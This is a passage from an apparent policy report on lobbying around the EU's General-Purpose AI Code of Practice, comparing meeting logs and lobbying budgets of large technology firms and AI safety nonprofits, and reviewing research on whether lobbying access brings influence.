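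The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In its closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 1,600 responses, and 18 working group meetings and plenaries. But the participants came from fewer than 400 organisations, so many of those organisations must have sent several people.

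### Which contacts a log would list

The chairs and vice-chairs were not Commission managers or political staff, so the Commission's disclosure rules did not require them to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

| Contact | Who took part | Would a public meeting log list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenaries and working groups | All participants | Probably not |
| Provider workshops | Model providers and chairs | Probably not |
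| Written comments | All participants | No |
| Work as a chair or vice-chair | 13 appointed experts | No |
| Meeting with a cabinet member | Any registered lobbyist who got one | Yes |
| Meeting with an AI Office head of unit | Any registered lobbyist who got one | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Meeting with an AI Office policy officer | Any lobbyist who got one | No |

The two "probably not" rows are inferences from the rules. An AI Office manager who attended a workshop might have had to list it, but the Commission could treat the workshop as a request for expertise, which the rules exempt.

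A group could therefore take part for nine months without adding an entry to its meeting record. Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit, joined plenaries, contributed to all four working groups and commented on several drafts, and meeting logs would not normally show any of this.

### The investigation of April 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl, argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code. The two groups interviewed participants, some of them anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments.

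The investigators' best evidence concerns the provider workshops. The reported list of invitees included fifteen American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifteen made up nearly half the list, which suggests that about 30 companies could attend. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and participants told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes.

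Most participants also had little chance to speak in the working groups. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, only react with emojis. Anyone who wanted a speaking slot had to apply before seeing the document under discussion. An official of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen to find possible allies.

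The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes these meetings more favourably, saying that participants could give verbal feedback and put questions to the chairs. Both accounts can be true if a few people with speaking slots talked while hundreds of others voted on questions.

Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. In March 2025 the Commission announced that the chairs planned one, along with another for companies that build on general-purpose models. By then the third draft was out. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

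A Commission spokesperson rejected the investigation's main claim. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes him as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary.

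The Commission could have defended the arrangement better by pointing out that providers have to follow the Code and that the drafters needed to know what was technically possible. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, one of the AI safety groups, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. It was right about the numbers, but a company in a room with 30 others and the chairs can say far more than a nonprofit in an online meeting with hundreds.

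The investigators also looked at Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written comments. This could give them real influence over which points the drafters noticed, though the investigators found no example of a distorted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. In June 2025, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about the matter to the European Ombudsman.

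The evidence that companies changed the text is mixed. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. This is much stronger evidence than a meeting count. But other groups may have asked for the same change, and the American government was also pressing the Commission over its AI rules.

Some politicians tried to reverse the change. Fortune reported in March 2025 that Brando Benifei and other current and former lawmakers who had worked on the AI Act had written to the responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, and that former negotiators had met AI Office staff the same day. Benifei left the meeting optimistic. The final text lists non-discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on when they identify risks, but not among the four risks that every signatory must address. Benifei's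 meeting with the AI Office would not be in a lobbying log either, because MEPs are not lobbyists.

Companies may have gained still better access after the third draft. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that leading American firms had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which wanted a stricter Code. They give no dates or supporting documents. If they are right, some of the meetings should be in the Commission's logs, but the firms' early access to the text would not be.

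### Six companies and one request

The Commission disclosed one 2025 meeting at which Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked a cabinet official for a simple code. Under the older rules, the public would have seen only the date, the official, the six companies' names and a subject such as "Code of Practice", and could not have told whether the companies wanted a simple code or stricter rules.

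The minutes also record the request and show that six competitors made it together. Knowing this helps with counting, because Integrity Watch EU would list the meeting in six rows although the official heard one shared message.

A "simple" code could still mean many things. An unsigned industry paper in Germany's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asks the drafters to "streamline and simplify" the text. Some of its suggestions would only merge overlapping commitments, but others would remove duties, including the duty to report near misses (serious incidents that almost happened). A researcher who finds a request for simplicity in the minutes would need the companies' written comments to know which kind of change they wanted.

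### Two vice-chairs from nonprofits

The Commission published short biographies of the 13 experts, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. The biographies identify Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of the group on technical safeguards, as founder and executive director of the German centre KIRA.

Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal management of risk. His Commission biography mentions the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) only among his previous jobs, but GovAI's staff profile, *Markus Anderljung*, describes him as its Director of Policy and Research while he was serving as vice-chair. A researcher who relied on the Commission's list would have missed this connection.

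So two of the 13 experts, both among the nine responsible for the chapter on safety and security, held senior posts at such nonprofits. Among the others, Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl helped build its technical teams. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, is one of the best-known scientists to warn about extreme risks from AI. These three may have shared many of the safety groups' concerns, but that is not enough to count them as the groups' representatives.

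None of the biographies lists a current post at a digital-rights group or a technology company. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP who chaired Anderljung's group, served on several nonprofit boards that her biography does not name.

A post like Anderljung's gives far better access than a high-level meeting. GovAI had one listed Commission meeting by January 2026. At such a meeting, a group makes its case to an official who might not pass it on to the people writing the rules. A vice-chair helps write the rules and can read the companies' objections, propose wording and defend it through several drafts. The chairs and vice-chairs also presented their work to national governments and MEPs, whom a small nonprofit might struggle to reach.

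The post also limits what a vice-chair can do for an employer. The AI Office chose the experts partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests, and their job was to combine the views of all participants. Anderljung had to agree on a text with 12 other people, and the Commission and member states then had to assess it. The companies also had a strong bargaining position, since a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have been embarrassing.

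It is also unclear whether Anderljung and Privitera changed the AI Office's views. The Office may have picked them because it already agreed with them about which risks mattered. In that case, their appointments reflect the standing of AI safety research in the Commission more than their own influence.

The final text fits the concerns of AI safety groups quite well. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Digital-rights groups had much more reason to be disappointed. Industry did not get everything it wanted either, since it had asked the drafters, in the paper in the German register, to make manipulation optional.

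### External assessment, from first draft to final text

External assessment means people outside a company test its model and review its safety measures. It was one of the most disputed parts of the Code, and AI safety groups cared a great deal about it.

Measure 17 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company released a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or a suitable third party could do the testing. The draft left much undecided, including who would count as a suitable evaluator in such a young industry. The measure was in the part on governance, the subject of Anderljung's working group.

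The third draft kept the requirement for outside assessment but added exemptions. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, objected that companies could avoid assessment if they had enough expertise of their own or if their model resembled one already judged safe. The first exemption would have especially helped the largest developers, which employ many of the world's specialists in testing AI models.

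Nine days after the third draft came out, Lisa Soder of the think tank Interface and Oueslati of The Future Society published *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), which called for outside assessment by default. They would have exempted a company only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to students grading their own exams, and pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes, boilers and very large online platforms. They also thought a firm requirement would encourage testing organisations to enter the market.

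The industry paper argued that external assessment should be optional. It said that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that few outsiders were qualified, and that nobody had yet established how to tell whether their tests were valid. It said the Code should encourage outside assessment only if a model posed new risks that the company lacked the expertise to assess, and the company could find a suitable assessor. Other industry bodies called the draft's external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

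The final Code kept the requirement but dropped the exemption for in-house expertise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess a model unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code does not count evaluators as independent if they depend on the company financially or operationally, or are under its management or control.

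On this point, the text moved towards the safety groups' position between March and July 2025, when companies reportedly had their best access. Anyone judging by the number of workshops and private meetings would have expected the opposite. The companies may have chosen to fight harder on other issues. An employee of an AI governance nonprofit said in the April investigation that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright, where the third draft already contained large concessions.

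The experts included the requirement in their first draft, four months before Soder and Oueslati published their proposal, so it can't have originated in the safety groups' campaign. Groups may have suggested it earlier, in the consultation before drafting began. The safety groups more plausibly helped remove the exemption for in-house expertise, but WITNESS also objected to it, and some of the experts may never have liked it. The Future of Life Institute's demand for third-party testing appeared in Germany's register only ten days before the final text, although the institute could have started lobbying for it much sooner.

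Anderljung is the most obvious link between a safety group and the measure, since the measure began in his working group's part of the draft. But this is weak evidence, because Schaake chaired the group, Anka Reuel was its other vice-chair, and the public drafts don't show who wrote which sentence. Internal drafts or emails from March to July 2025 would reveal much more, particularly if they showed who proposed deleting the exemption and why.

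The result also had limits, because the Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not. Companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The trade association CCIA Europe complained on the day of publication that the Code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers. According to the European Commission's page about the Code, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, later confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to comply with the law.

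### The Advisory Forum and the scientific panel

The AI Act provides for two permanent advisory bodies that could give outsiders regular access after the Code is drafted. The Advisory Forum is meant to bring together companies, civil society and academics to advise the Commission and the AI Board on applying the law. The scientific panel of independent experts focuses on general-purpose AI. It can warn the AI Office about a model's systemic risks, and the Commission can then apply the stricter rules to that model.

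Applications to join the Forum closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. That month, 30 organisations and five individuals protested in a letter to the head of the AI Office, which Statewatch published as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They wrote that the Commission had already started or finished important work on applying the law. Without the Forum, they argued, groups needed established contacts and a presence near Brussels to be heard.

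EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, the consumer group BEUC and Amnesty International signed the letter, but none of the seven AI safety groups on the narrow list did. They may have been content with other channels, or the organisers may not have asked them. The scientific panel probably suits the safety groups better, because it deals with the most capable models and its members are chosen for technical expertise. But members serve as individuals, as the Code's vice-chairs did, so a safety group's record in the Transparency Register might not show that one of its researchers had a seat.

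## The technology industry's meetings and budgets since 2024

The logs contain little about the Code of Practice but much about the technology industry's other contacts since the European elections of June 2024. According to a Financial Times count of these contacts published on 1 October 2026, Google had 302 meetings with the Commission and Parliament in that period, Apple had 257 and Amazon had 239. Each had more than any European company.

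The three AI safety groups with available figures had 15 listed Commission meetings between them over several years. Comparing that total with Google's 302 would be unfair because Google lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and the two counts cover different officials and dates. A better comparison is possible, but it has some gaps.

### The Financial Times count

*Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), an article on the Swedish news site Realtid, reports that the newspaper matched the Transparency Register with the meeting records of Parliament and the Commission. The newspaper found errors and incomplete entries, so its journalists went through the material by hand and checked some of the results. They describe the figures as estimates. Google's total includes its subsidiaries.

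| Company | Meetings since June 2024 | Declared lobbying costs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 302 | €5.5–6 million |
| Apple | 257 | €8–9 million |
| Amazon | 239 | €9–10 million |

Reports of the analysis give different spending figures for Google and Apple. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) puts Google's spending at only €4.5 million. That is probably the previous year's figure, since Google's declared spending rose by €1 million between 2025 and 2026. Apple's figure varies because companies declare their spending as a range. *Apple among biggest corporate lobbyists in Brussels, per report* (Mendes, 2026) gives both ends of the range, while *Apple jednym z największych korporacyjnych lobbystów w Brukseli* (iMagazine, 2026) uses the upper end when it reports that Apple spends more than Total, Volkswagen and Airbus combined.

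The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment ranked above the companies, with 431 and 410 meetings, and Amazon came 14th. Companies and trade associations still had more than 63 percent of all meetings with registered organisations, because many more businesses than nonprofits lobby. Andersen also notes that environmental groups have struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy, despite their many meetings.

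Andersen also reports that MEPs had about 29,000 meetings with organisations that were not in the register. The true number is probably a good deal lower, because many of these organisations may be registered under another spelling.

### What business spends

In June 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League*, a study of the 173 companies and trade associations that plausibly declared lobbying budgets of at least €1 million a year. It uses register data from 11 May 2026. Together, these organisations declared at least €381.75 million, 7.8 percent more than the same organisations had declared a year earlier and 49 percent more than in 2020.

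The total is a minimum because the researchers used the lower end of each bracket and left out everyone who declared less than €1 million. They also excluded consultancies and law firms, because a client's fees could otherwise count twice. NGOs and think tanks are missing because they no longer declare a lobbying budget.

The 23 largest technology companies and associations declared €73 million, or 19 percent of the total. That put them ahead of finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) and chemicals and agribusiness (€46.5 million). Their combined budget had grown by 58 percent since 2020. Meta declared €10 million or more, the top bracket.

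The growth figures probably overstate the trend, because the study covers only organisations that had passed €1 million by 2026 and compares their budgets with what they had declared before. It would leave out a company that cut its budget from €1.2 million to €900,000 but include one that made the opposite change. The previous edition, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025), found €343 million among 162 organisations, which would suggest growth of 11 percent, but part of that increase comes from having more organisations on the list.

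The declarations contain large errors. After the 2025 edition, the two groups complained to the register's secretariat about suspicious entries. The resulting corrections removed about €45 million in over-reported spending, roughly half of it by deleting whole entries, and added €2.45 million. Nine companies and associations had to raise their figures, and the groups consider under-reporting a significant problem. The researchers removed 16 entries from the 2026 list because of over-reporting. Most of the 16 had few or no meetings with senior Commission officials, and none had a Brussels office or a pass to enter Parliament.

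An earlier study by the same two groups gives a much higher total for technology. It covered all 733 registered digital organisations, not only those spending more than €1 million. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) reports that the digital industry declared €151 million in October 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. The number of organisations had risen from 565, partly because AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had arrived in Brussels and partly because of the new transparency rules. Some of the 34 percent increase in spending may therefore be money that companies had not previously declared. The ten largest spenders, whose total rose from €40 million to €49 million (Euronews, 2025), are a better guide to how much established lobbyists increased their budgets.

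### More meetings or more disclosure?

By 27 April 2026, the second von der Leyen Commission, which took office in December 2024, had logged 27,523 meetings with lobbyists. Kergueno found in Integrity Watch EU data that this was more than in the whole 2019–2024 term. NGOs took part in 16 percent of the meetings. About 3 percent of the organisations on the register, 500 in all, accounted for 47 percent of the meetings, an average of roughly 26 each. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests.

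Kergueno counted 5,813 lobbying meetings in the new Commission's first four months, compared with 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term, but attributed the difference largely to the rules that made directors and heads of unit publish their meetings too.

Suppose a small nonprofit meets cabinet members twice a year and heads of unit six times a year. Its record would show only the two cabinet meetings in 2024 but all eight meetings in 2025, even though its access had not changed. A company with the same habits would show the same fourfold rise, so it would be fair to compare the two organisations within 2025, but not to compare either one with its own past.

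Parliament's figures have a similar break, because ordinary members did not have to publish any meetings for most of the previous term. MEPs logged 63,518 meetings between June 2024 and April 2026, almost as many as the 64,151 logged in the whole of that term.

Commissioners and their cabinets have had to publish their meetings since the end of 2014, so the rule change cannot explain an increase in their meetings. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026), an analysis by a German news outlet, found that meetings between companies and cabinet members reached their highest level in 2025. Companies had 40 percent of cabinet meetings, trade associations 29 percent and NGOs 16 percent, according to The Good Lobby (2026), a group that promotes fairer lobbying. The NGO share was 22 percent in the first von der Leyen Commission. The gap was wider in the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner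 in charge of simplifying EU law, where business had 84 percent of meetings and NGOs 7 percent.

The choice of which officials to count also affects which companies look best connected. Airbus had more cabinet meetings than any other company, but Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings than Airbus in the Financial Times count, which included MEPs and Commission managers.

The two percentages may overstate the NGOs' decline. Table.Media's *Commission* (2024) counted 15,692 meetings between lobbyists and Commissioners or their cabinets from 2019 to 2024. Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025), citing Table.Media, reported that NGOs had 2,747 meetings in the same period. If both numbers cover the same officials, the NGOs' share was 17.5 percent and has hardly fallen since. The 22 percent figure may exclude the Commissioners' own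 meetings or be based on a broader definition of an NGO.

The stage of a Commission's term also affects the comparison. Transparency International EU reported that NGOs had 27 percent of high-level meetings in the first 100 days of the first von der Leyen Commission, compared with 18 percent at the same point under her predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker. Their share must then have dropped during the term, whichever of the two later figures is right. The best comparison for 2025 would therefore be the previous Commission's first full year, although the pandemic disrupted most of it.

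Parliament's records can also be compared over time, because its rules for MEPs have barely changed since November 2023. *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026) reports that leading American technology firms had 44.5 meetings a month with MEPs after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, up from 37.1 in the months from July 2024. That 20 percent rise is more convincing than any comparison with the previous term. But some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because in July 2024 the new Parliament was about to take its summer break and had little legislation to work on.

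### Most of Google's meetings were about something else

Google's 302 meetings dealt with cloud computing and children's safety online, among other subjects. Only 22 were about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Even those may have had little to do with AI safety, because the package would also give companies more freedom to train AI models on personal data, and data protection is itself a large lobbying subject. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a campaign by technology companies to weaken data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland.

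Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had 146 meetings with the Commission between January and June 2025, according to the October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

| Subject | Meetings | Share of the 146 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 58 | 40% |
| Data centres and cloud services | 23 | 16% |
| Digital Services Act (online content) | 17 | 12% |
| Digital Fairness Act (consumer protection) | 16 | 11% |
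| Digital Markets Act (competition) | 16 | 11% |

AI was the most common subject of the 146 meetings, but at least 60 percent included no mention of it. A comparison using all 146 would count the companies' meetings about app stores and electricity supply, topics on which no AI safety group was competing for access.

The 58 AI meetings are still a generous measure of lobbying on severe risks, because a company can discuss AI with an official for an hour and talk only about copyright, investment or how soon the law will apply. During these months many policymakers were calling for a delay to the AI Act, and the technology association CCIA wanted the EU to suspend it. A safety group would care about such a delay, but a meeting about the timetable need not cover testing models for dangerous capabilities. Perhaps only a handful of the 58 meetings dealt with severe risks, and the published minutes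 could show how many.

The count may also miss AI meetings whose subject lines mentioned only "simplification" or "competitiveness". Researchers could once sort meetings by the Commission's topic categories, but Kergueno notes that the Commission abolished these in 2024, so researchers now have to rely on the subject line.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be better comparisons than Google. AI is their main business, so a much larger share of their meetings should concern the rules that safety groups work on. Kitson cites an analysis by the Dutch outlet Emerce that lists both among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026, but does not give the number for either company.

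### A comparison with the Future of Life Institute

A fair comparison would count only meetings about AI, with the same set of officials over the same period, and divide the number of meetings by each organisation's staff and by its spending. The Future of Life Institute is the best safety group to compare with the companies because it is the only one on the narrow list with a known figure for its EU advocacy spending, but its records are only partly comparable with theirs.

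| | Five technology companies | Future of Life Institute | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | January–June 2025 | June 2021–early 2026 | Six months against four and a half years |
| Officials | Commission, described as high-level | Commission, high-level | The companies' count may include more managers |
| Meetings | 146 | 7 | The institute's may include a duplicate |
| Meetings on AI | 58 | At most 7 | The institute also works on other technologies |
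| AI meetings per year | 116 | About 1.5 | Six months doubled, against a long average |
| Yearly EU lobbying costs | About €35.5 million | €446,619 | All subjects for the companies |
| AI meetings per €1 million | 3.3 | 3.4 | All of the above |

The companies' costs are the sum of what each declared around that time: at least €10 million for Meta, €7 million each for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and about €4.5 million for Google. The figure of 146 meetings counts each meeting once. The study's totals for each company, as quoted by 9to5Mac, range from 27 for Meta to 43 for Amazon. They add up to 170, 16 percent more than the actual number of meetings, because companies sometimes attended together.

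The companies had far more total access than the institute, even allowing for the mismatches. If all seven of the institute's meetings had taken place in those six months, the companies would still have had eight times as many on AI. At its average pace, the institute would have had about one meeting in that time.

The rates per euro are nearly identical, but the calculation probably understates the companies' rate because it divides their AI meetings by all their lobbying spending, including spending on competition law and data centres. If they spent 40 percent of their lobbying budgets on AI, matching AI's share of their meetings, they had about 8.2 AI meetings per €1 million, more than twice the institute's rate.

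Other corrections would favor the institute. It had only two EU staff in January 2022 and probably spent much less then than in 2024, so its early meetings cost less than the table implies. If the companies' 146 meetings include some with heads of unit, the companies also have an advantage that comes only from the 2025 rule change. The institute had just seven meetings in total, so two more would raise its rate by almost 30 percent.

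Staff time is harder to compare. The institute had 3.25 full-time equivalents (FTE) and held slightly less than half a meeting per FTE each year. The digital industry had 890 FTE in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report*. Dividing the 58 meetings by 890 would be wrong because those lobbyists work for 733 organisations, and only five of these held the meetings.

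The five companies would have had the same number of AI meetings per lobbyist as the institute if they employed about 250 full-time-equivalent lobbyists, or 28 percent of the industry's total. They accounted for less than a quarter of the industry's spending, so they probably had fewer lobbyists than that and somewhat more meetings per lobbyist than the institute. Their register entries from mid-2025 would show how many they had. However, the institute's team was smaller in its early years, which would raise its own rate and could remove the difference.

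The figures for Parliament cover more similar periods. The same five companies had 232 meetings with MEPs in the first half of 2025, and the institute had at least four, all with Brando Benifei or Michael McNamara. But the companies' figure covers every MEP and every subject, while the institute's comes from the logs of these two MEPs, who specialise in AI.

Those two logs allow the closest comparison, because the officials and dates are the same and both sides work mainly on AI. From November 2024 to early June 2026, they list eight meetings with AI safety groups and six with OpenAI and Anthropic. This result is much more favourable to safety groups than any of the industry totals, but Benifei and McNamara are the MEPs a small AI group would approach first. A large company can also meet the hundreds of others who vote on the law. Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario found that the five companies met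 206 different MEPs between January 2025 and mid-2026.

The number of meetings per euro or per post is also a narrower measure than total meetings. It can suggest whether officials are more willing to meet one kind of lobbyist than another, but an official who hears from technology companies every week and from a safety group once a year hears mostly the companies' arguments, however much each meeting cost.

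### Trade associations, consultancies and think tanks

Besides the five companies' own meetings, the industry has access through trade associations. In 2025, cabinets had almost three-quarters as many meetings with trade associations as with individual companies. DigitalEurope, whose members include many of the large technology firms, held 27 passes to enter Parliament, as many as Google and Microsoft combined. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had 101 meetings with MEPs from January 2025 to mid-2026, on technology and many other subjects.

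Adding all these meetings to the companies' totals would overstate the companies' access, because an association has to find a position its members can agree on. A German engineering firm, for example, may want the developers of AI models to carry more of the legal duties, while Google wants them to carry fewer. It is better to report associations in a separate column and include only their AI meetings.

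Payments to consultancies complicate budget comparisons between technology companies and AI safety groups. According to Marinescu, the large technology companies spend more than €9 million a year on consultancies, lobby groups, think tanks and similar organisations, including €2.84 million from Amazon and €2.3 million from Apple. Some of this money may already be in their declared budgets, so adding it could count it twice. The Future of Life Institute's figure includes its payments to a consultancy, so a matched comparison should also include the companies' consultancy payments.

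Some access came through workshops, as it did with the Code of Practice. Before proposing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops it called "reality checks". LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The imbalance was much greater than in the cabinet meetings.

Think tanks are the hardest case. Marinescu reports that all five companies fund Bruegel, the Centre for European Reform, CEPS and the Centre on Regulation in Europe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that the industry also supports, rejects the idea that such money makes research unreliable. It told the Dutch research group SOMO, for the investigation *Innovation or irrelevance*, that critics who point to funding avoid the substance of its analysis. The foundation is right that a paper can be sound regardless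 of who paid for it.

Funding still matters when researchers decide whether to count an organisation with safety groups or with industry. The broad list of groups that work on AI includes CEPS and the Centre on Regulation in Europe, two think tanks that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon help fund. Using that list to measure safety groups' access would count meetings with these think tanks as meetings with safety groups. The narrow list avoids this but leaves fewer meetings to compare.

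## Studies that test whether meetings bring results

Political scientists and economists have tested whether meetings change laws by linking the EU's meeting logs to draft regulations, share prices and speeches in Parliament. Organisations that often meet the Commission's most senior people seem to get their way somewhat more often. There is much less evidence for organisations with only a handful of meetings, such as the AI safety groups whose meeting counts are known.

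### Why officials agree to meet lobbyists

The political scientist Pieter Bouwen treats access as a trade in which officials give their time to lobbyists who supply information that officials can't easily produce themselves. The information may be technical expertise, or knowledge of what an industry wants across Europe or in one country. The Commission has the greatest need for expertise because it drafts the laws. Parliament has more use for the Europe-wide view, and national governments in the Council want to know about their own industries. Bouwen's *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Corporate Lobbying in the European Parliament* (2003) uses interviews to test the theory on Parliament.

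Bouwen was writing about companies, but his theory fits research nonprofits quite well because even a group with two people in Brussels may have expertise that officials need. However, an official can take the information and still decide against the group.

Other researchers have looked at which organisations get the most access. *Prioritizing Professionals?* (Albareda, 2020) found that groups with more professional capacity to produce policy expertise had more access to Commission officials. *The Revolving Door and Access to the European Commission* (Belli and Beyers, 2024) linked access to hiring former officials. Large organisations can more easily produce expertise and hire former officials, but small ones can make such hires too. For example, one of the Future of Life Institute's first two EU staff was a former Dutch diplomat.

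*Does Access Mean Success?* (Logeart 2024), an economics working paper, covers organisations that had commented on draft EU regulations. The odds of having had a high-level Commission meeting were about 2.5 times as high for organisations from the EU as for similar organisations from elsewhere. Odds here are the chance of having had a meeting divided by the chance of not having had one. They were about 80 percent lower for academic and research institutions than for companies. The Future Society, in Boston, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, in Britain, may therefore have started at a disadvantage.

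### How researchers measure influence

Researchers usually measure influence in one of three ways. The first is to trace a single decision through its drafts, letters and meetings to find out who proposed what and when. Tarrant and Cowen (2022) used this method to study large technology companies and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for online platforms. Tracing can show that a clause appeared before a lobbyist asked for it, which rules the lobbyist out as its source. But it takes a long time and depends on documents that may be secret, as with France's 2022 proposal on general-purpose AI. Researchers may also learn little about one law from studying another.

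A quicker method is to interview the people involved, as Rasmussen (2015) did to study business influence on a few laws in Parliament. Participants know things that no document contains, but they also have reasons to slant their answers. Lobbyists want funders to believe that their work succeeded, and officials would rather not admit that they copied a company's wording.

Researchers can also compare what each organisation wanted with what the final law contained. This works for hundreds of organisations at once, but a group that asked for something the Commission had already decided to do will score as well as one that changed the Commission's mind.

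Results from this approach vary with the laws researchers choose. Logeart cites Bunea (2013), who found that business groups did better than others in five environmental consultations, and Hermansson (2016), who found that they tended to succeed in nine, even without expertise on the issue. She also cites Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), who found that citizen groups were more likely to succeed.

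### Why meetings and success can go together without any effect

Researchers who add meeting logs to these comparisons will often find that organisations with more meetings had more success, but the meetings may not be the reason.

Lobbying success can lead to meetings, which researchers call reverse causation. If a nonprofit's proposal appears in a draft law, officials may invite the nonprofit to explain how it would work in practice. The log then shows a meeting and the law contains the proposal, but the meeting happened because the proposal was already in the draft.

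Selection is another problem, because the logs contain only the meetings that officials granted. Biguri and Stahl (2024), whose *Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?* studies companies' meetings with Commissioners, point out that they cannot see which companies were refused a meeting. They think Commissioners probably choose the companies that seem most promising and interesting to them, typically large and well-established ones. Such companies might do well in Brussels even without the meetings.

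The meeting and the success can also have a shared cause, most obviously that the official already agreed with the group. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 200 nonprofits each ask for one change to a draft law. Officials already like 100 of the changes and doubt the other 100. They prefer to meet people they agree with, and they adopt 60 percent of the changes they like and 20 percent of those they doubt, whether or not they have met the group.

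| Officials' view before any meeting | Met officials? | Nonprofits | Changes adopted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | Yes | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| In favour | No | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Doubtful | Yes | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Doubtful | No | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Both combined | Yes | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Both combined | No | 100 | 28 | 28% |

In the first four rows, which account for what officials thought before the meeting, a meeting makes no difference to a nonprofit's chances. The last two rows leave out those earlier views, so a meeting seems to nearly double the chances. Real data usually looks like the last two rows because officials rarely publish what they thought before a meeting.

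Real officials and lobbyists can also hold similar positions for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *Information or Context* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2015) examined why the Commission's position is closer to some lobbyists' positions than to others', and found that the context of a proposal explained this better than the information lobbyists had supplied. If that is right, supplying information may get lobbyists a meeting, as Bouwen argued, without getting the Commission to agree with them.

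### Comments on draft regulations

Logeart's study deals with these problems better than the others. The Commission adopts many detailed regulations without a vote in Parliament or the Council. It publishes drafts, and anyone can comment for four weeks. Logeart collected 482 of these regulations from 2015 to 2023, along with 129,153 comments. Most came from citizens, but 8,319 came from companies, associations, NGOs and other organisations.

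Senior officials have already approved each draft, so the drafts are a good record of what the Commission would have adopted if nobody had commented. Logeart looked for comments that matched the later changes. Her simpler test counted a comment as successful if it shared a sequence of words with the changed text, and 29 percent of the organisations' comments did. She also had the language model GPT-4 judge whether the changes reflected each comment, and by that measure 13 percent succeeded.

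She read some of the successful comments and found that many had led to an exemption for the commenter's own sector, especially if the commenter was a company. Others had delayed a rule, sometimes by up to ten years.

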